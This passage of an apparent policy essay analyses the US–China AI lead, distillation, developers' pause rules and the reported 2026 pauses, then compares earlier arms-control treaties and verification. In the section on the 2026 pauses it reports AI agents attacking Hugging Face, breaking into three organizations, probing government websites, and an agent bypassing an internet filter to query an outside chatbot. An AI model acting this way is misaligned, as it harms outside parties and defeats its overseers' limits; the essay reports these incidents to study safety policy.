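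The evidence behind these figures is limited. IFP calibrated its estimate partly on experiments by DeepSeek, and ChinaTalk itself calls the available evidence scarce. In one study, training on material from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. This result shows how much a weak model can gain from a strong one by the same developer, but the 6.5-month figure depends on how much a large model near the frontier gains.

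*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that people have oversold the effect of distillation. It accepts that the outputs of frontier models help developers get started on reasoning, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress or that losing access to them would stop it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* examined Anthropic's claims about how three Chinese companies had used its model, and called the impact "very mixed". A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation had spread widely in industry, but noted that it cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

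Anthropic, which is not a neutral judge, attributes the strength of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, supports action against distillation but concedes that benchmarks alone cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from gains due to copying.

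The American countermeasures of autumn 2026 may provide better evidence. Anthropic says the measures have reduced the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99%, although it expects some distillers to get around its defenses. It might also give up 5 to 7% of its revenue. If IFP is right and the measures hold, the gap should gradually grow from about seven months toward 13. If the skeptics are right, it should hardly change. Tom's Hardware reported a forecast in between, of nine months. But the United States restricted rented chips at almost the same time, so if the gap is wider in 2027, that alone would not be enough to tell which measure caused it.

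Another possible reason China trails by so little is that its labs use compute more efficiently. ChinaTalk finds this unconvincing, because labs with more compute can run more experiments and so should find at least as many improvements. Chinese innovations also spread to American labs. On this view, efficiency gains in either country, such as DeepSeek's, provide only a temporary advantage.

### What happens when there is nobody to follow

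The Hindustan Times article compares Chinese labs to a water-skier, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. If the comparison is right, slower progress by American companies at the frontier would slow China too.

Some of China's AI leaders worry that imitation could keep them from taking the lead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese news outlet LatePost, he said that copying Claude would help close the gap but make it "difficult to truly surpass". Another report said that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that unless China closed the gap between originality and imitation, it would "forever be a follower". A person familiar with DeepSeek told AI Under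 Heaven that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars.

Suppose that drafting can bring a developer up to the leader's level but no further. The Chinese labs are 6.5 months behind with drafting and 13 months behind without it. If the American labs stopped, the Chinese labs would catch up after 6.5 months, but their own compute would not take them further until about 13 months after the stop. In that case, the leader could pause for twice as long as its measured lead before a rival passed it.

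ChinaTalk argues that if American labs kept building but held their models back for another six months, the balance might not change much, because Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. It also argues that limiting the compute American labs may use would shrink their lead, though by less than people expect, because each further gain in capability takes several times more compute than the last.

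The assumption that copying stops at the leader's level may be wrong. Chinese researchers could use models as strong as the leader's to speed up their own research, and a developer with a good starting model could improve it in ways the leader had not tried. *The Imitation Trap* also credits Chinese labs with leading the world in research on efficient models. If American companies stopped releasing models, Chinese companies would have a strong reason to invest in original work.

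A follower might struggle to take the lead during a one-year pause, because its staff, budgets and habits are built around catching up, but in ten years it could change all of them. Zhang's ban suggests that at least one large company has already begun to do so.

A follower that could not overtake the leader could still reach parity. A Chinese developer that always stayed one month behind would leave the American leader very little time to pause alone if the leader feared that its rival could continue without it, so the follower theory reduces the danger only if the leader believes it.

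### When parity by 2035 is plausible

If drafting continues, China can reach parity with less compute than the US. If parity means a lead of two months and drafting still recovers half of the lead, Chinese labs would need a little over 40% of American labs' compute at the present growth rate, or about 65% at half that speed. To reach those shares by the end of 2035, starting from a sixteenth, their compute would have to grow 24 to 30% a year faster than American labs' compute. Reaching equal compute would require it to grow 36% a year faster.

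Those rates are not implausible, but China would need a source of chips to reach them. Parity by 2035 is plausible if China learns to make advanced chips and fast memory in large quantities by about 2030, which would leave it several years to add to its stock of compute. It is also plausible if Washington allows large sales of advanced chips or stops enforcing its rules on renting them. In both cases, parity becomes more likely if American investment falls, if China pools its compute in one project while American companies stay divided, or if American labs fail to limit drafting. If the United States alone capped its compute for years, that would have the same effect on the lead as faster Chinese growth.

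Parity by 2035 is not plausible if the controls on chipmaking tools hold and Chinese factories cannot work around them. Huawei's output would have to rise from its current level of about 1–2% of American output while China lost access to foreign chips, and extra electricity or engineers could not make up the difference. If progress also slowed because algorithms became harder to improve, the lead in months would get longer. At half the present speed and with a ratio of 16, the lead would be 13 months even with drafting, about twice what it is now.

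A gradual catch-up that never reaches parity falls between these cases. If the American advantage fell from 16 times to 8 times by 2035 and progress stayed as fast as it is today, the lead with drafting would be just under five months. A nine-year delay would then have shortened the lead by less than two months. If progress slowed to half its current speed, the lead would be nearly ten months, which is longer than it is now.

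## What companies and governments have done with the leads they had

If advanced AI arrives late and the front-runner loses months of lead, safety suffers only if it would have spent those months on safety work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on how much their caution depends on their rivals. In the summer of 2026, both had to decide whether to stop work while close competitors continued.

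### Company rules that mention competitors

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that promise with plans the company expects to carry out in any case and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone. Anthropic reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

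An appendix describes what Anthropic still promises in relation to competitors, but it does not cover the case in the last row of the table.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
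| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A competitor is close and lacks strong safety measures | No promise to delay |

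Anthropic's written policy follows the second premise, with one qualification. A close competitor does not by itself release Anthropic from its promise to delay, because if that competitor has strong safety measures, Anthropic must still match those measures. In the online race experiment, players similarly reacted more reliably to an opponent's last move than to the size of their lead.

The conditions for these promises are also hard to meet. The top model on Epoch's index typically keeps its place for about seven weeks, so Anthropic could rarely have clear evidence that no competitor was about to catch up. It also cannot easily see how careful its competitors are. If it is unsure about both, neither promise to delay applies.

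A model counts as highly capable only if it could dramatically speed up research in a field such as AI. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic set the threshold at either a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is probably due to automated research. Its example of a doubling is effective compute growing 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. If rivals sped up as much, a given compute advantage would equal half as many months of lead, so the promise to use up a lead would start to apply just as leads were getting shorter.

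The change had reasons besides competition. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old rules, declaring that a model had reached a new danger level could force Anthropic to pause, which gave it a reason not to declare one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one of the people behind the change wrote that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if others did not.

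Anthropic must now publicly justify decisions that rely on what competitors are doing. If it goes ahead partly because other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, its regular risk report must compare its models and precautions with theirs. If that reasoning is a major factor in the decision, both the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must approve the report.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company, whatever the size of its lead, to lower the safeguards it requires in an area such as cybersecurity if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness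 Framework* describes the rule as a response to changes at the frontier of AI development.

A developer far behind the leader could trigger this clause, because a capability can be dangerous without being at the frontier. If AGI arrived later, more developers would have time to build a system with such a capability, so the clause gives some support to the argument about timelines even if the leader stays as far ahead as it is now.

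If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the framework also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule does not mention rivals. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's rule for Critical models became relevant after a large group of its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI then concluded that Astra, its next flagship model, might also have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company paused some of its frontier training. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules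 Get More Complicated* reported that the model had not taken part in the attack, but that OpenAI had delayed parts of its development to build stronger safeguards.

Axios reported in August that OpenAI had stopped deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. This kind of training rewards a model for completing tasks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that its largest planned run of this kind had stayed on hold until August 28.

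At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, OpenAI paused some of its work again. The Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent in a training run had bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and announced that it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models where tools were involved. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI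 had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests.

| Date | Developer | What stopped | What came before | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning | Hugging Face attack, Astra near the Critical level | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until August 28 |
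| Announced August 31 | Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity evaluations | Break-ins at three organizations | Several weeks |
| Announced by September 25 | OpenAI | Work with tools on its most capable models | Agent evaded an internet filter | Until OpenAI trusts its new safeguards |
| Reported September 28 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its limits in tests | No new date given |

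Two weeks is less than a third of the seven weeks that a model typically leads Epoch's index, and about a fifteenth of America's seven-month lead over China. Anthropic's pause of several weeks could have used up most of a typical lead over a domestic rival, and OpenAI's September pause had no fixed limit. Read strictly, the second premise implies that companies with rivals this close should not have paused.

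Each of these pauses followed an incident or a worrying test result, and no company paused because it had decided it was far enough ahead. An attack on another company also brings legal and political trouble, so OpenAI had reasons to stop that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

The pauses set the companies back less than it appears, however, because they covered only certain kinds of training and other work presumably continued. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in August also seem to have overlapped, which would have left the gap between the two companies about the same. That resembles the pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although there is no sign that the companies arranged it. These cases also don't show whether a larger lead would have made the pauses longer.

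OpenAI also adopted some lasting measures that slow its work. It was rewriting its framework in August, and its new monitoring takes about 20% extra compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If that overhead applied to everything a lab does, it would set the lab back by a little under a month at the current growth rate of effective compute. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI wrote that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It acknowledged that its new requirements slow releases.

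Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar claim in a follow-up to his September essay on pacing, writing that the company had given up substantial parts of its commercial lead (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Outsiders cannot easily check this, and Anthropic still had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index in late November. OpenAI was holding back a model while its main rival was ahead, which is better evidence that a company will sometimes accept falling behind.

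### Amodei's case for pacing within the lead

Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he changed his mind about slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet.

He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. In his view, researchers can learn so much from today's models that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. This supports the assumption in the earlier calculations that a month of safety work close to the danger is worth much more than an ordinary month. It also means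 that a delay now is worth more than one ten years ago would have been.

His plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which slows it least. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman backed the proposal and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. It also lists Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters.

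Amodei argues that the size of the American lead limits how far the second step can go. If democracies slow down by more than their lead, he writes, Chinese projects that have not slowed down "will pull ahead". He therefore proposes keeping the lead "as large as possible", through stricter export controls and measures against distillation, to leave room for pacing.

A lead of about seven months would give democracies only part of the year or two that Amodei wants. The other five to 17 months would have to come from a larger lead or an agreement with China. If Chinese labs struggled to get past the frontier without American models to learn from, democracies might have closer to 13 months, enough for the lower end of his range. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks possible would match the time he asks for.

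A lead gained by slowing China down is compatible with pacing, unlike one gained by speeding up American AI. If American companies used automated research to get further ahead, they would bring forward the danger they wanted time to prepare for, and might have less time to prepare despite a longer lead.

### How large a lead would be enough

Amodei does not say how large a lead would be enough, an objection Qian made in a December 2026 essay. When she visited Washington, several people told her that the United States should first widen its lead, so that it would be more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead was far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better".

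Qian argues that how big a lead people demand depends on how threatened they feel. Benchmarks have shown China months behind throughout the past year without calming anyone, so she doubts that a bigger gap would. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. In September, Bauschard (2026) had asked in *The Race to What?* which capabilities the United States needed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

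A simple sum shows which number is missing. A leader that wants to spend $S$ months on safety and still finish $K$ months ahead needs a lead of

$$L = S + K.$$

Amodei gives a value for $S$, the year or two that he thinks would make a large difference. The United States would then need a lead of 12 to 24 months to finish level with China, or 19 to 31 months to finish as far ahead as it is now. Neither he nor the people Qian met give a value for $K$. If the aim is to make $K$ as large as possible, whoever is ahead can never give up any of the lead, however large it is.

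President Trump has come close to that position. In September, he opposed slowing down because the United States was ahead and had to stay there, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). Amodei, by contrast, thinks the lead gives the country room to slow down. But Trump's administration had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January, which is hard to explain if every month of lead is too precious to give up. It was apparently willing to risk part of the lead for trade.

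Trying to widen a lead may also make the rival more hostile. Alberto reports that China's government dismissed Amodei's call as a Cold War playbook, and that the state-run *Global Times* saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity can cancel the benefit of a wider lead.

Others think the United States is already far enough ahead to start. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, measures its lead by its advantage in compute, which he puts at nine to one, rather than by the few months its models are ahead. Compute runs AI researchers and experiments, as well as AI workers across the economy and, if necessary, for the military. He expects the compute advantage to matter more as AI improves.

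At the present rate of growth, having nine times the compute gives a lead of about ten months, before accounting for drafting. A pause in training would shrink a country's lead in models, but the country could still use its larger stock of compute afterwards, as long as it had kept that stock. Parrack therefore considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute and the United States could not.

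ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. It argues that Chinese labs depend on American progress, so the United States would probably lose only part of its lead by slowing down. Revenue lost by American companies would also not necessarily go to Chinese ones. On this view, the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China.

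Parrack and ChinaTalk answer Qian's question by estimating what would be lost in a slowdown. The estimates may be wrong, but officials could at least check them against events, which makes them more useful than a demand for more lead that gives no figure.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

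It coordinates rivals on some of the common standards in Amodei's second step but on none of the limits on the rate of progress. It also leaves out Chinese developers, so it could not have slowed American companies without using up some of their lead over China.

The audits could still help companies hold back together, since secrecy is an obstacle to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But they would help only if the auditors examined unreleased models and made their findings known. Auditors who reported only to a company's own board would do little to reassure its competitors.

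Amodei notes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. He is presumably thinking of antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce. The law may therefore have hindered a joint slowdown. The principles for legislation he proposed later that year include audits, a speed limit to prevent fully automated AI research, and pacing.

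### Whether the lead has been the limit

Incidents and developers' own judgement decided when they paused. If the size of their leads had limited their caution, they should have paused for roughly as long as those leads allowed. OpenAI's two-week pause in August used well under half of a typical lead over a domestic rival, and its September pause had no time limit. Leads may have influenced how long the pauses lasted, but the public record does not show it.

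The US government had much more room to slow down than the companies did. With China about seven months behind, it could have required every American developer to slow down for some of that time, but it chose not to. A 14-month lead would have made no difference, because the president opposed slowing down.

This weakens the argument about timelines. The earlier illustration, in which a two-year delay shortened the lead by six months, assumed that the leader would have spent all six months on safety. If it would have spent only a fraction $f$ of that time on safety, the delay loses $60f$ ordinary months of safety work and gains 24. Waiting is therefore better whenever $f$ is below 40%, even without an agreement. OpenAI's August pause used about 7% of the national lead.

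That figure is too low to apply directly to the future. Companies may use much more of their lead once their systems are more dangerous, which is when Anthropic's promise to delay is meant to apply. Anthropic's policy is the clearest evidence for the second premise, since a company with a good safety reputation decided it could not promise to stop alone while a careless rival was close behind. But Anthropic's nearest rival is usually American, so a law that bound all American developers would replace a margin of a few weeks with one of about seven months, whether or not the date of AGI changed.

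## Leads, parity and agreements in earlier arms races

People who welcome a late arrival of advanced AI hope that governments will use the extra years to agree on limits. Others think a large lead would bring an agreement. Rendall and colleagues discuss a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wanted the United States to stay well ahead and use its lead to build an international safety regime. On that view, a delay that let China catch up would make an agreement less likely. Earlier arms races allow a rough test of whether time brings agreements and whether parity prevents them.

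### How long agreements took

The table covers six successful negotiations and one failure, the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships and other large warships. The Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty committed countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them. SALT I froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the same leaders signed on the same day, restricted defenses against those missiles. The last two negotiations produced bans on biological and chemical weapons.

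| Agreement | Weapon appeared | Talks began | Treaty signed | Years from weapon to treaty | Length of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1906 (HMS *Dreadnought*) | November 1921 | February 1922 | 16 | 3 months |
| Baruch Plan | 1945 | June 1946 | Never | – | Deadlock within 7 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1945 | October 1958 | August 1963 | 18 | 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945 | 1965 | July 1968 | 23 | 3 years |
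| Biological Weapons Convention | 1930s (Japan's program) | 1969 | April 1972 | About 40 | 3 years |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | 1957 (first intercontinental missile) | November 1969 | May 1972 | 15 | 2½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1915 | 1980 | January 1993 | 78 | 13 years |

The talks column gives the first formal negotiations on each treaty, but looser discussions often began earlier. For example, diplomats in Geneva had discussed chemical weapons since 1968, and counting from then would make those talks 25 years long.

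Across the six successes, the median time from weapon to treaty was about 20 years, and the median length of the talks was three. In every case, at least 70% of the wait came before formal talks began. Delaying AGI by two or three years would therefore leave enough time for a typical negotiation, but only if governments were ready to start one now. If they are not ready, the shortest wait in the table, 15 years, is a better guide. Fifteen years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would end in 2037.

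Starting early does not guarantee success. Governments held their first summit on AI safety within a year of ChatGPT's release, but Baruch presented his plan only 11 months after the first atomic test, and it still failed.

Treaties also take time to come into force. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the official text of the Washington Naval Treaty, dates the exchange of ratifications to August 1923, 18 months after the signing. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years.

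Some of the waiting was useful because it gave monitoring technology time to develop. Soviet leaders resisted Western inspectors on their territory for decades. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) credits satellites, seismic monitoring and air sampling with eventually breaking that deadlock, because they let each side watch the other from a distance.

Waiting also ended the chance to control the world's uranium, as the planners of 1946 had wanted to do. They believed uranium was rare, but Summerscales writes that by the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it, and controlling the mines was no longer practical. Control of advanced chips could be lost in the same way if China learned to make its own.

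### Who was ahead when states agreed

| Agreement | Balance of power | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | United States and Britain level, Japan at 60% | Spies and press reports |
| Baruch Plan | American monopoly | Proposed international inspections |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | United States had six or seven times as many warheads as the Soviet Union | Each side's own instruments |
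| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five nuclear powers, with the United States about three to one ahead of the Soviet Union | Inspections of civilian plants in countries without the bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention | United States had already given up its weapons | None, only complaints to the UN Security Council |
| SALT I and ABM Treaty | Near parity in missile launchers | Satellites |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Two large stockpiles of similar size, American and Russian | Inspections on site |

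The Baruch Plan was the only one of the seven to fail and the only one proposed by a country that had a monopoly. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned the uranium mines and inspected nuclear sites, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have begun to destroy its bombs only after this system was in place. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on the bomb first and measures to enforce it afterwards. Under either order, one side would have had to make itself vulnerable before it could be sure that the other would comply.

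Neither side changed its position in the next six months. Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had no chance without Soviet agreement, and the Department of Energy says it was a dead letter by early 1947.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, expected the American and British lead in atomic weapons to last no more than three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. They thought only international agreements could provide security. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

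A rival that expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to accept a deal that keeps it in second place. On a long timeline, China might likewise refuse limits until it had caught up, and no agreement would bind either side while the American lead shrank. However, the Baruch Plan failed for reasons besides the American nuclear monopoly. Stalin's government distrusted foreign inspectors, and American officials never considered concessions on the main terms.

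A deal between unequal navies was possible in 1921. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) explains that the conference aimed at naval disarmament and a new order in Asia and the Pacific. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened by proposing to stop building capital ships, the largest warships, for ten years and to fix the American, British and Japanese fleets at a ratio of 10 to 10 to 6.

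Japan accepted the smallest share partly because an arms race would have strained its economy. Its chief delegate also saw that the Americans would have to shrink their own fleet, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. In return, Japan won limits on the fortification of American and British bases in the western Pacific, which left its navy dominant there, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. A trailing country may accept less than parity if an unrestricted race would leave it further behind and the leader also gives up something the trailing country values.

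The ratio alone did not secure the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. In 1912 Britain was aiming for 16 modern battleships to every ten German ones, almost the same proportion as the treaty set between the American and Japanese fleets. But talks between Britain and Germany failed because Germany also wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war.

The Partial Test Ban is the main evidence against the idea that agreement requires parity. It came less than ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union nearly went to war. The American Foreign Service Association's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* says that the crisis shook both leaderships and first prompted real nuclear arms control. Test-ban talks had gone on for years, but in July 1963 negotiators finished in less than two weeks by leaving out underground tests,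 because they could not agree on how to inspect for them.

The Cuban missile crisis is also a warning against treating a large lead as safe. One common explanation is that the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba to make up quickly for American nuclear superiority.

Parity mattered more for SALT I. In 1964 the United States proposed that both countries freeze their long-range missiles and bombers at existing levels. The Soviet Union had far fewer and refused, partly because a freeze would have made its inferiority permanent. By 1972 it had caught up. SALT I allowed it more launchers, while the United States had more warheads, so each could claim to be at least equal. The United States also had more reason to negotiate, since it could no longer expect to win the race by building more weapons. This fits the tabletop exercise in which China had little to offer a United States that was far ahead.

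Historians also give reasons for these treaties that do not depend on parity. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that governments negotiate for disarmament, stability or advantage, often for several at once, and that the Nixon administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. By this reasoning, a leader that expects to lose ground might sign early to preserve part of its advantage. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees arms control as one way the two superpowers contained challenges to their joint dominance. That fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which mainly restricted other countries. If Cameron is right, new competitors in AI could make a global treaty harder to reach but give the United States and China a shared interest in a narrower one.

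### Why inspections stop many agreements

Parity does not help rivals reach an agreement if neither side can check what the other is doing. In theory, two rivals should nearly always prefer an agreement to an arms race, because it could leave them in the same relative position at lower cost. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that rivals seldom reach one because inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal so much about the other's forces that they endanger it.

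In their model, a state that might cheat pays a cost $k$ in each period for a secret effort that produces the weapon with probability $\lambda$. If the effort has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability $\tau$. Let $S$ be what the two states together save by keeping their agreement, and $G$ what the cheat would gain from the weapon, compared with being punished. If $\delta$ is the weight of the next period relative to the present one, an agreement without inspections can hold only when

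$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k.$$

The right side is the temptation to cheat, and the left side is the most a cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it.

Suppose the disputed issues are worth 10 in total. A conflict would leave the monitoring state with 6 and the potential cheat with 3, so avoiding it saves 1. The new weapon would raise the cheat's share from 3 to 9, a gain of 6. With $\delta = 0.9$, $k = 0.1$ and a 10% chance of success in each period, the monitoring state has to detect a failed effort at least 43% of the time. If the chance of success rises to 15%, the minimum rises to 75%.

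Inspections can raise the rate of detection, but they may also help the monitoring state in a conflict. If they help it too much, it gains more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. In the same example, the agreement can hold if inspections improve the monitoring state's prospects by up to about 9% when the chance of success is 10%, but by only about 4% when it is 15%. So when a state can acquire a weapon faster, its rival needs to see more of its activities, but the state can safely reveal less.

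The two conditions explain why the powers limited warships between the world wars but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in the open, where spies could count the hulls. Countries could quickly convert civilian aircraft factories to make bombers or, if they had conscription, expand their armies, so only inspections could have verified limits on armies and air forces. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France would then have doubted Britain's promise of protection against Germany. American officials feared that inspections would let the Japanese learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

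The Washington treaty limited some warships but not the number of cruisers, so the powers began to compete in building cruisers. This competition led them to negotiate again in 1927 and 1930. An AI agreement that limited only the size of training runs might similarly shift effort toward better algorithms or toward running existing models on a larger scale.

Coe and Vaynman argue that SALT I succeeded in 1972, where the proposed freeze of 1964 had failed, because satellites could by then count missile silos without the other side's permission. But the Soviet Union also reached parity in those eight years, so the comparison cannot show which of the two changes, both of which needed time, made the agreement possible.

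The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles between the United States and the Soviet Union gives clearer evidence for the effect of inspections. These missiles traveled on trucks, so satellites could miss them. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, it asked for access to a single factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The agreement took seven years, and much of the progress came from finding a check that revealed less.

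In Iraq, the two sides never found such a check. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman argue that he feared the inspections would help the United States overthrow him, which American officials were trying to do. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and this contributed to the 2003 invasion.

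Arms agreements without verification are easier to sign but also easier to break. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense research group, argues that hostile rivals will not limit capabilities they consider critical, and that Washington is reluctant to act on violations for fear of damaging the process. The Soviet Union's secret expansion of its biological weapons program after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention supports this argument. However, the convention had no inspections, so its failure is weak evidence against treaties that include them. By contrast, Wolfsthal (2020) writes in *Why Arms Control?* that agreements between the superpowers arguably kept the nuclear race from getting worse, but he is discussing verified agreements.

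### Leads, real and imagined

The history of the atomic bomb also bears on whether a leader with time to spare will use it to be careful. Fear of a German bomb was the main reason for the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program. In November 1944, investigators following the Allied armies found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a working weapon. The United States was years ahead of the rival it had been racing, but the project continued at full speed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for reasons of conscience, but hardly anyone else did.

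The United States was still at war with Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, so the end of the race with Germany did not remove every reason to hurry. But the case is still evidence against the assumption that a leader would use a larger lead to take more care. By then the Manhattan Project had thousands of staff and enormous factories, which gave it momentum, and a new purpose replaced the old one.

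The United States also raced to close a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence forecast that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, largely because of satellite photographs, the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, fewer than the United States had.

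The Kennedy administration kept building anyway, and by 1967 the United States had more than a thousand intercontinental missiles. The mistaken estimate was one cause, but the armed services and their suppliers also wanted the missiles. The Soviet Union responded with its own build-up and drew level by about 1970.

A leader's behavior therefore depends on how far ahead it thinks it is. Rendall and colleagues compare American talk of an AI race with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. Estimates of China's distance from the frontier differ enough to allow such exaggeration. Better measurement would help, as the satellites did in 1961, but it may come too late to change plans, as it did for the American build-up.

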